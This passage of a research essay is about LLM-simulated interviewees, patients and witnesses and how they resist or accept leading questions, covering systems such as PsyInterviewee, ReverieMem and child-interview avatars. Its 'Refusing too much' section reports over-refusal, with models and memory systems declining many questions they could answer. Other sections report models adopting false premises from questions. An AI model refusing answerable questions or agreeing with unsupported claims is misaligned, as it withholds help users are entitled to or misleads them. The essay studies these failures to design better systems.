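In many interviews with simulated people, a second language model asks the questions. Developers of AI interviewers for real people already write neutrality rules into the prompt. Interview-GPT, for example, is told to ask one question at a time, offer no ideas about how to answer, pass no judgement on the answers, and restate them mainly in the respondent's own words. Wuttke and colleagues gave similar rules to an AI that interviewed people in Germany about migration, in a study with 571 respondents. Such rules need retesting whenever the model changes. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their prompts with the newly released GPT-5, it lost focus and asked far too many follow-up questions, so they went back to GPT-4o.

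Sun and colleagues compared ChatGPT with untrained adults as interviewers of 78 children who had watched a short film. A researcher asked the children the questions ChatGPT generated. The proportion of recommended questions was no higher for ChatGPT than for the adults. ChatGPT's questions drew out less false information in total, but only because there were fewer of them; the amount per question was no different. The version of ChatGPT used in the study is now several generations old.

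Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, audited their own AI interviewer for leading questions. SparkMe and a rival system, MimiTalk, each interviewed 35 workers about their use of AI. Another language model then read the transcripts and scored the interviewers' questions for "cleanness", using a rubric from earlier work on qualitative interviewing:

- 1, strongly leading: the question suggests a specific answer, and the reply raises doubt about whether it reflects the person's own experience.
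- 2, mildly leading: the question adds some content or a presupposition, but the reply shows no sign of compliance.
- 3, contextually clean: the question introduces a topic or follows the interviewee's logic without adding assumptions.
- 4, clean repeat: the question restates or extends what the interviewee said.
- 5, classically clean: the question uses only the interviewee's content or universal concepts.

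The top three grades are hard to tell apart, so Anugraha and colleagues merged them into a single score of 3. SparkMe's questions then averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk's 2.973. Only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's scored 1. Going by these averages, roughly 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's were at least mildly leading, which is about one or two in a 40-question interview.

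One MimiTalk question that scored 1 was "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?" This question is loaded unless the worker has just said this, so the evaluator needs the transcript to judge it. A SparkMe question that also scored 1 invited the person to say more about how learning to write prompts had changed their work. Anugraha and colleagues consider it only mildly leading, so the evaluator was sometimes too strict.

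Human ratings were somewhat less favourable. Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research read 20 of the transcripts and rated how well the interviewers avoided imposing their own assumptions. SparkMe averaged 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20, a difference that could be due to chance. On their scale, 3 means occasional mildly leading wording and 4 means only rare borderline cases. The experts preferred SparkMe's follow-up questions but remarked that it sometimes asked long, multi-part questions with a lot of framing. An interviewer that builds on every answer has more opportunities to introduce its own assumptions.

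The rubric would need to change before anyone used it on interviews with simulated people, because the difference between a 1 and a 2 depends partly on whether the reply seems to come from the person's own experience. The nurse's reply about her husband and her exhausted evenings seems to, because it contains details that the user never mentioned. A leading question would therefore appear milder when the model invents such details more fluently. An auditor should score the question without considering the reply, and treat anything missing from the record as new content even if the simulated person has already mentioned it.

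### Rehearsing on simulated people

Some researchers test their questions on simulated people before they interview real ones. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rehearsim, a program built for this. It invents participants based on published research about the relevant group, and a checker flags answers that don't address the question, contradict earlier answers or include unsupported personal details. Twenty-one qualitative researchers used it to revise their own interview plans.

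Nine of them worried that the simulated interviews were unrealistically easy. One said the answers "covered everything", so she hardly wanted to ask a follow-up. Real interviewees are often brief or confused, and when one asks "What do you mean?", the researcher learns that the question is unclear. A cooperative simulation answers what the researcher probably meant, so a poor question appears to work.

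The results are consistent with this worry. After using Rehearsim, the researchers rated their plans as deeper and more complete, but they felt little better at spotting vague, leading or incomplete questions. Seventeen of the 21 changed their plans, but only two made changes that coders linked to the clarity of the questions. The study had no comparison group, so even the improvements might have come from spending an hour or two thinking about the plan.

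Rehearsal did expose at least one hidden assumption. A researcher studying how students order food online had asked how long they took to decide. One simulated student described choosing when they already knew what they wanted to eat, and the researcher realised that her question took this for granted. She rewrote it to compare different situations. But the simulated student had gone along with the assumption, and a user who tries the burnout question on the nurse can't count on her to object either.

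### From children to models

Ground rules carry over to language models most directly, because a developer can write them into the prompt. The model then receives the rules with every reply, so it doesn't have to remember them as a child does. It still has to recognise when a question contains a mistake, which the children also found harder than remembering the rule. How well children followed one rule was only weakly related to how well they followed another, so a developer should test separately whether a simulated person admits ignorance and whether it corrects the user.

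*Effects of interviewer support on children's memory and suggestibility* (2019) combines 15 experimental studies and finds that children resist suggestive questions better when the interviewer is warm rather than neutral or unsupportive. The benefit came from support that didn't depend on what the child said. This kind of rapport has no obvious counterpart in language models, because a model has no nervousness for the interviewer to ease. A friendly user might just as easily make the model more agreeable.

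The risks of rapport are easier to transfer to simulated people. Tamm and colleagues asked 187 adults to imagine that the police were interviewing them about a former teacher, with some imagining that he had abused them and others that he hadn't. The participants rated most of the revised protocol's supportive phrases as helpful, but felt that some pressured them to meet the interviewer's expectations. Tamm and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of the revised protocol included no children to whom nothing had happened, so its effect on such children is unknown. A simulated nurse with no burnout in her profile is in a similar position. If a user says kindly, "I really want to understand what you went through," the sympathy suggests that she went through something.

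Much of the forensic approach also exists to protect a witness's memory, which fades and can be altered by a question, as in Loftus's study with the non-existent barn. The nurse's profile doesn't change over time or when she is asked a leading question, so a user who has asked one can usually discard the conversation and start again.

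## Building a simulated person that does not adopt unsupported claims

A developer can change the simulated person as well as the questions. The easiest way is to add a few lines to the prompt. For the nurse, they might be: "Check what each question takes for granted. If the profile contradicts it, correct it. If the profile doesn't mention it, don't confirm, deny or explain it. Always answer the part that the profile supports." Without the last line, the model might answer the burnout question with only "I can't say" and omit that she left in 2019.

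### Finding the words to abstain

The developer also has to decide how the nurse should abstain, because most of the natural phrases make a claim of their own.

| Reply | What it implies | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "I never said I was burnt out." | She hasn't mentioned burnout before | The user claims that she said it, and neither the record nor the conversation contains it |
| "I don't recall." | She has forgotten | The record describes a memory problem, or the designer of an invented person has given them a limited memory |
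| "I'd rather not go into that." | There is something to go into | The record covers the topic and describes her as guarded about it |
| "I left in 2019, but I haven't said why." | Nothing beyond the record | Most other gaps in the record |
| "The profile doesn't give her reason for leaving." | Nothing about her, but it ends the role-play | The user will treat the answer as fact |

The last reply steps out of the role. It suits surveys, research and simulations of historical or public figures, where a reader could mistake an evasive in-character answer for biographical fact. If a pupil asks a simulated Beethoven about a quarrel that no source mentions, "I don't recall" suggests that the quarrel happened. It's better to tell the pupil that no source mentions it.

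In a practice interview, stepping out of the role spoils the exercise and shows the trainee where the profile ends. Models sometimes do this unprompted. When Tang, Ou and colleagues tested characters with hidden false claims in 2024, some replies included phrases like "I am just an AI". A developer can avoid this by keeping the reply in character and putting a note beside it. The example transcripts in *DIPSY* already link the patient's replies to profile items, so a reply with no link could carry the note "not in the profile".

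### How far an instruction goes

A model without a firm rule for handling gaps in a profile may fill the same gap differently each time. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a simulated patient said in one session that it had had psychotherapy and denied it in two others. Its profile didn't mention past therapy, so it supported neither answer.

Some developers set a default answer for questions that the profile doesn't cover. In SAPS, a patient simulator from 2024, the patient denies anything specific that isn't in the profile, which makes the answers consistent but no better supported. Another simulator, which *MoBayes* uses for comparison, defaults to "I don't know".

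Models often don't follow an instruction to abstain. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave AI agents questions that their search results couldn't answer. Three of the agents, running on two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, abstained 24.4% of the time on average. Telling them in the prompt to abstain raised this only to 32.3%. When the search tool returned a refusal with an explanation, they abstained 83.7% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the instruction had more effect than the tool's refusal. They abstained 1.4% of the time with neither, 17.3% with the instruction and 3.2% with the refusal.

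These agents were answering factual questions from search results, and a short profile should be easier to check. But about 65% of their wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage the agent had just seen, much as the nurse takes "burnout" from the question. The results for the first three agents also suggest a better design, in which a separate step searches the profile and gives the model a finding such as "nothing about burnout", so the model doesn't have to detect that the information is missing while it writes a reply in the nurse's voice.

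### Facts that the conversation cannot change

The most complete version of this idea is PsyInterviewee, a simulated mental health patient by Zhang and colleagues. They wanted to avoid patients that respond to the interviewer's manner but pick up false facts, as well as patients that keep their facts straight but give everyone the same flat answers. PsyInterviewee therefore lets the conversation change what the patient discloses and how, but never the facts about the patient.

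The facts sit in a read-only list taken from the profile, which includes explicit negatives. For each question, the program then goes through these steps:

1. It separates what the interviewer is asking from what the interviewer is assuming. It marks each fact the question asks for as supported, denied, partly supported, unknown or not applicable, and cites a profile entry wherever it finds support.
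2. It rates the interviewer's empathy, pressure and respect for boundaries, and uses the ratings to update two numbers, the patient's openness and defensiveness.
3. It plans how much to disclose and at what length, from a single phrase to a short narrative.
4. The model writes a reply using the permitted facts and the plan.
5. A verifier compares the reply with the profile. One of the errors it looks for is adopting an interviewer's claim. If it finds a serious error, the model may have to try again under tighter constraints.
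6. The accepted reply joins the conversation history. The patient can refer back to it, but it doesn't count as evidence for any later claim.

The program keeps the interviewer's unconfirmed claims in its memory and labels them as unconfirmed. The rule against unsupported claims also applies to hedged answers, since "probably a few hours" still asserts a duration that the profile may not contain.

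The two numbers in step 2 determine how the patient reacts to pressure. Leaving out a small term for respecting boundaries, if *e* is the rating for empathy and *p* the rating for pressure, openness moves a fifth of the way towards a target on each turn:

target = 0.35 + 0.32*e* − 0.45*p*

new openness = 0.8 × old openness + 0.2 × target

The program keeps the target between 0.05 and 0.85, and openness starts at 0.35. Suppose an interviewer scores 1 for pressure and 0 for empathy. The formula gives a target of −0.10, which the program raises to 0.05, so openness falls to 0.29 after one question and to about 0.08 after ten. A nurse built this way would say less and less to a user who kept insisting she was burned out, but whether she was burned out would remain unknown.

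Zhang and colleagues constructed an example of this danger. A patient's profile records about five months of low mood and about six months of reduced social contact. The interviewer asks, "During these six months of low mood, what has changed?" A patient who accepts this premise has applied the duration of the social withdrawal to the low mood, and may later use the wrong figure to explain how the illness began. The error is small but hard to catch, because "six months" does appear in the profile. The verifier therefore has to check that each detail belongs to the right fact.

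### How well PsyInterviewee works

The evaluation used 30 patient profiles, 24 adapted from a synthetic set of Chinese psychiatric dialogues and six written by the researchers. An AI counsellor that couldn't see the profiles interviewed each patient for 25 turns. Qwen3.7-Plus played the patients in both PsyInterviewee and four older designs, which the team had adapted to the task. Qwen3.7-Plus and a DeepSeek model then separately rated the transcripts from 1 to 5.

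| Design | Clinical grounding (Qwen judge) | Clinical grounding (DeepSeek judge) | Consistency (Qwen judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkDep-inspired | 2.69 | 1.12 | 4.87 |
| SAPS | 1.71 | 1.37 | 4.41 |
| PSYCHE | 1.30 | 1.00 | 4.93 |
| Patient-Ψ | 1.27 | 1.01 | 4.97 |
| PsyInterviewee | 3.68 | 2.31 | 4.53 |

Clinical grounding measures whether the profile supports what the patient claims. An interview starts with 5 points and loses some for each turn with a confirmed error. One error of medium importance lowers the score to 3.2, and minor errors in five turns are enough to lower it to the minimum of 1. An interview can therefore score near 1 even if most of the replies were accurate, and PsyInterviewee's score of 3.68 is still consistent with about one error per interview.

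The consistency scores support the earlier point that a simulated person can be consistent without being faithful. Patient-Ψ hardly ever contradicted itself, yet the Qwen judge gave it the lowest grounding score. In one interview, its patient said she had a friend or relative stay on the phone until she got home. The only related detail in the profile is that she checks her emergency contacts before going out.

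PsyInterviewee is built on Patient-Ψ, so comparing the two helps show what its added components do. In a separate set of interviews, removing the fact-checking component lowered PsyInterviewee's grounding score from 3.57 to 1.55, not far above Patient-Ψ's 1.27. That component clearly accounts for most of the gain over Patient-Ψ.

The evidence is limited because all the simulated patients ran on one family of models and spoke Chinese. The more favourable judge was the same model that had played the patients, and no mental health expert reviewed the judgements. The most important limit here is that the counsellor asked neutral questions with no planted false claims. A second experiment used neutral, comforting and pressuring interviewers, but "pressure" meant demanding a direct answer, and the scores measured the patient's manner. PsyInterviewee seems well designed for leading questions, but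 nobody has yet tested it on a dedicated set of them.

It would also need changes before it could simulate the nurse. The verifier checks clinical claims and lets harmless or non-clinical errors through, so an invented husband might well pass. A developer would have to extend the protected facts to her family, her work and her reasons for leaving. A fuller record, such as a real person's answers about their symptoms, would also help because it leaves fewer gaps to protect.

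### Training characters on false claims

The methods so far leave the model unchanged, but a developer can also train it on examples of characters rejecting false claims. In 2024, Tang, Ou and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as 180 characters, warning it about each false claim. They then removed the warnings and trained smaller models on the resulting conversations.

*ERABAL* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) refined the method. Its program alters a true fact about a character and writes a friendly question that assumes the altered version is true. It then produces one reply that fits the true fact and one that goes along with the false one. The model first learns to imitate the good replies. In a second stage, direct preference optimisation, it trains on both replies together and learns to make the good one more likely than the bad one.

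After both stages, Mistral-7B's score for rejecting questions outside a character's knowledge rose from 0.77 to 0.89, and Baichuan2-13B's rose from 0.72 to 0.88. Most of the gain came from the first stage. General role-play training on ten times as many dialogues helped less, raising the scores to 0.80 and 0.79.

In *ERABAL*'s main test, which uses trap questions, Mistral's score rose from 0.45 to 0.61. The score measures how often GPT-4 could tell from a reply which of four characters was speaking. A reply that sends greetings to Harry Potter's dead parents could still be recognizable as his, so the score doesn't directly measure whether the model accepts false premises.

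The method also has a drawback for private people. During training, the model sees only a short description of the character, not the detailed source behind the correct reply. This is fine for Harry Potter, because the books were probably in the model's earlier training data. For the nurse, it might teach the model to invent facts when correcting the user, as in "It wasn't burnout, it was my back." Training examples for private people should include the record, and many of them should have "I haven't said" as the right answer. Both methods date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of what training would do for a current model.

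### Memory limited to what a character could know

The record sometimes contains an answer that the simulated person wouldn't know. Suppose a simulated witness left the room before a fight, and the case file records that a man threw the first punch and hit a woman. If a lawyer asks the witness, "You saw him hit her, didn't you?", the file supports the claim that he hit her but not that the witness saw it.

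*Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for characters from novels. For example, Inspector Lestrade shouldn't confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made while Lestrade was elsewhere, even though the deduction was correct. The paper's system, ReverieMem, stores first-person summaries of the scenes each character was present for, and a list of facts from the book, each labelled with the characters who could know it. A character can retrieve only their own scenes and the facts labelled for them. If these don't support an answer, the character has to say so in their own voice.

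The ReverieMem evaluation used 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 questions, and for the other 1,944 the right choice was "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge". All versions below used GPT-5 mini.

| Version | Correct when the character could know | Correct when the character couldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% |
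| Ordinary search of the book | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| ReverieMem without the list of facts | 10.8% | 93.1% |
| ReverieMem with the facts but no limits on who knows them | 55.0% | 49.8% |

Letting characters search the whole book made them much better informed but almost unable to admit ignorance. Limiting each character's knowledge improved both measures, but the benefit depended on accurate labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels, characters answered only 30.5% of the questions they should have been able to answer.

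However, the questions they had to decline were about true events, and declining was always a listed option. Rejecting a false claim in an open conversation is probably harder. The labels also took work, since a language model assigned them and the researchers checked them against the text. They would add little for the nurse, because she would know everything in her profile.

### Refusing too much

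A system can easily look faithful by refusing everything. The version of ReverieMem without its facts declined 93.1% of the questions it should have declined, more than the full system did. The researchers combined this score with the score on questions it should have answered, using a weighted harmonic mean, which falls sharply when either score is low. This version got 17.8%, against 73.3% for the full system. An average over all the questions would have given the version without facts about 47%.

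Over-refusal is common in ordinary models too. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) edited questions and their source texts so that some became unanswerable and others only slightly trickier. With a single source text, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. When it spotted a problem, it identified the type correctly only 54.1% of the time. A simulated person needs to know which problem it has found, because it should abstain when a fact is missing and offer a correction when one is contradicted. Claude 4 Sonnet managed both better, but its accuracy at refusing for the right reason fell from 73.0% with one source text to 36.1% with several. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't help. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

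Memory systems face the same trade-off between refusing unanswerable questions and answering the rest. *REMem* (2026) compares several systems on answerable and unanswerable questions about long conversations. Graphiti refused 83.6% of the unanswerable questions, but about 580 of its 954 refusals were to questions it could have answered from the conversation. The REMem system refused 56.8% of the unanswerable questions, and about 90 of its 344 refusals were to answerable ones.

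The right balance between invented claims and needless refusals depends on who will use the answers. For a simulated public figure, an invented memory is worse than a needless "I haven't spoken about that". A practice patient who won't confirm a symptom in the profile can lead a trainee to the wrong diagnosis, so needless refusals also do harm there. A developer building a survey twin of the nurse can let it predict her opinion of early retirement but forbid it to invent her reasons for retiring.

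Too many refusals also make a simulated person seem less like a person. *MentalHospital* (2026) builds simulated psychiatric patients from health records and tests the design by removing parts of it. Retrieving only relevant facts reduced invention, but without the part that governs how the patient speaks and behaves, a patient could be accurate and still lack clinical realism. Like PsyInterviewee, *MentalHospital* achieves both by handling facts and manner separately, so a patient can be faithful to the record and still be hesitant, irritable or slow to open up.

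### Should a practice witness give in?

Researchers who train people to interview children have good reasons to want a simulated child to give in to leading questions, which the discussion so far has treated as a failure. In a real interview, a bad question can produce a false allegation, and trainees never see this happen if they practise on a simulated child that never gives in.

The child avatars in this field give in to leading questions about as often as research suggests real children do. *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children* bases the rates on experiments in which researchers could check whether the answers were true. *Effects of combining feedback and hypothesis-testing* gives four-year-old and six-year-old avatars different probabilities of saying "yes" to a closed question. If an interviewer asks, "Was your dad or your uncle at home?"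 and neither is in the avatar's memory, it may answer "My uncle", which the researchers count as a wrong detail.

Pompedda, Antfolk and colleagues (2017), in *A Combination of Outcome and Process Feedback Enhances Performance in Simulations*, had 48 psychology students in Italy interview four avatars each. After each interview, some students learned what had really happened to the child, some got feedback on their questions, some got both and some got neither. These are the averages for the last three interviews:

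| Feedback | Recommended questions | Wrong details per interview |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 0.92 |
| What really happened | 29.9% | 0.97 |
| The student's questions | 45.9% | 0.25 |
| Both | 49.2% | 0.47 |

The three groups with feedback averaged 0.56 wrong details, compared with 0.92 for the group without. But the students who only learned what had really happened produced as many wrong details as those who got no feedback. Students apparently learned much more from comments on their questions than from being misled by an avatar and then hearing the truth. This somewhat weakens the case for an avatar that gives in to leading questions. The experiment is not conclusive, because each group had only 12 students and every avatar gave in.

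Later studies confirm that avatar training with feedback improves people's questions. Haginoya and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 2,208 interviews by 394 people, which also found that feedback led to more correct conclusions. In *Experience and Long‐Term Training Effects in Simulated Child Sexual Abuse Interviews*, child protection workers and students had lost little of the improvement four months later. Better questions may not always bring better answers, however. In *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Mock Investigative Interviews with Adult Witnesses*, Tohvelmann and Santtila (2026) had people interview real adults playing witnesses. Recommended questions made up 67% of those asked by people who had received feedback, compared with 49% for those who hadn't, but the two groups drew out similar numbers of correct and incorrect details.

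A simulated witness can be designed to discourage bad questions without saying anything false. *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children’s Advocacy Centers* suggests programming an avatar to elaborate only on open questions and to give minimal or barely comprehensible answers to the worst ones. This gives trainees a reason to ask better questions. But it also teaches them that leading questions produce useless answers, although the real danger is that the answers will be convincing but false.

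A stronger reply is that a language model's willingness to agree cannot stand in for a child's. The developers of the avatar in that study trained GPT-3 on 741 mock interviews. The avatar still gave roughly as much detail when asked questions like "Do you remember what he did next?" as when given open prompts, although young children often answer such questions very briefly. If a model trained for the purpose did not reproduce that pattern, there is little reason to expect an ordinary model to agree with leading questions as often as a child of a particular age. Its rate of agreement could also change whenever the developer switched to a newer model.

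So a practice witness should give in by design. A developer could keep the facts fixed, as in PsyInterviewee, and program the witness to give in with a set probability. The model would only word the false answer, which the program would record as false and show to the trainee afterwards. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) takes a similar approach to forgetting. Its simulated participants answer from a bank of memories, and the program adds random noise to the search so that they sometimes miss a relevant one. "I don't recall" is then an accurate reply, because the participant has failed to find a memory that exists.

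None of this justifies making a simulation of a real person suggestible. The child avatars are invented, so their false answers don't misrepresent anyone. But if a simulation of a living nurse says she is burned out, a user may repeat that claim about her. A trainer who needs a suggestible nurse can use an invented one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues go further and discourage using their system to simulate any real, identifiable person.

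A survey twin is the hardest case because it can also be too resistant to false premises. Suppose a company wants to predict how customers will answer a questionnaire that contains a loaded question. Real people will accept some false premises, so a twin that corrects every one will predict their answers badly. The twin should accept them about as often as people do in the human baseline. The company can use the twin's answers to predict what customers will say, but not as evidence of what has happened to them.
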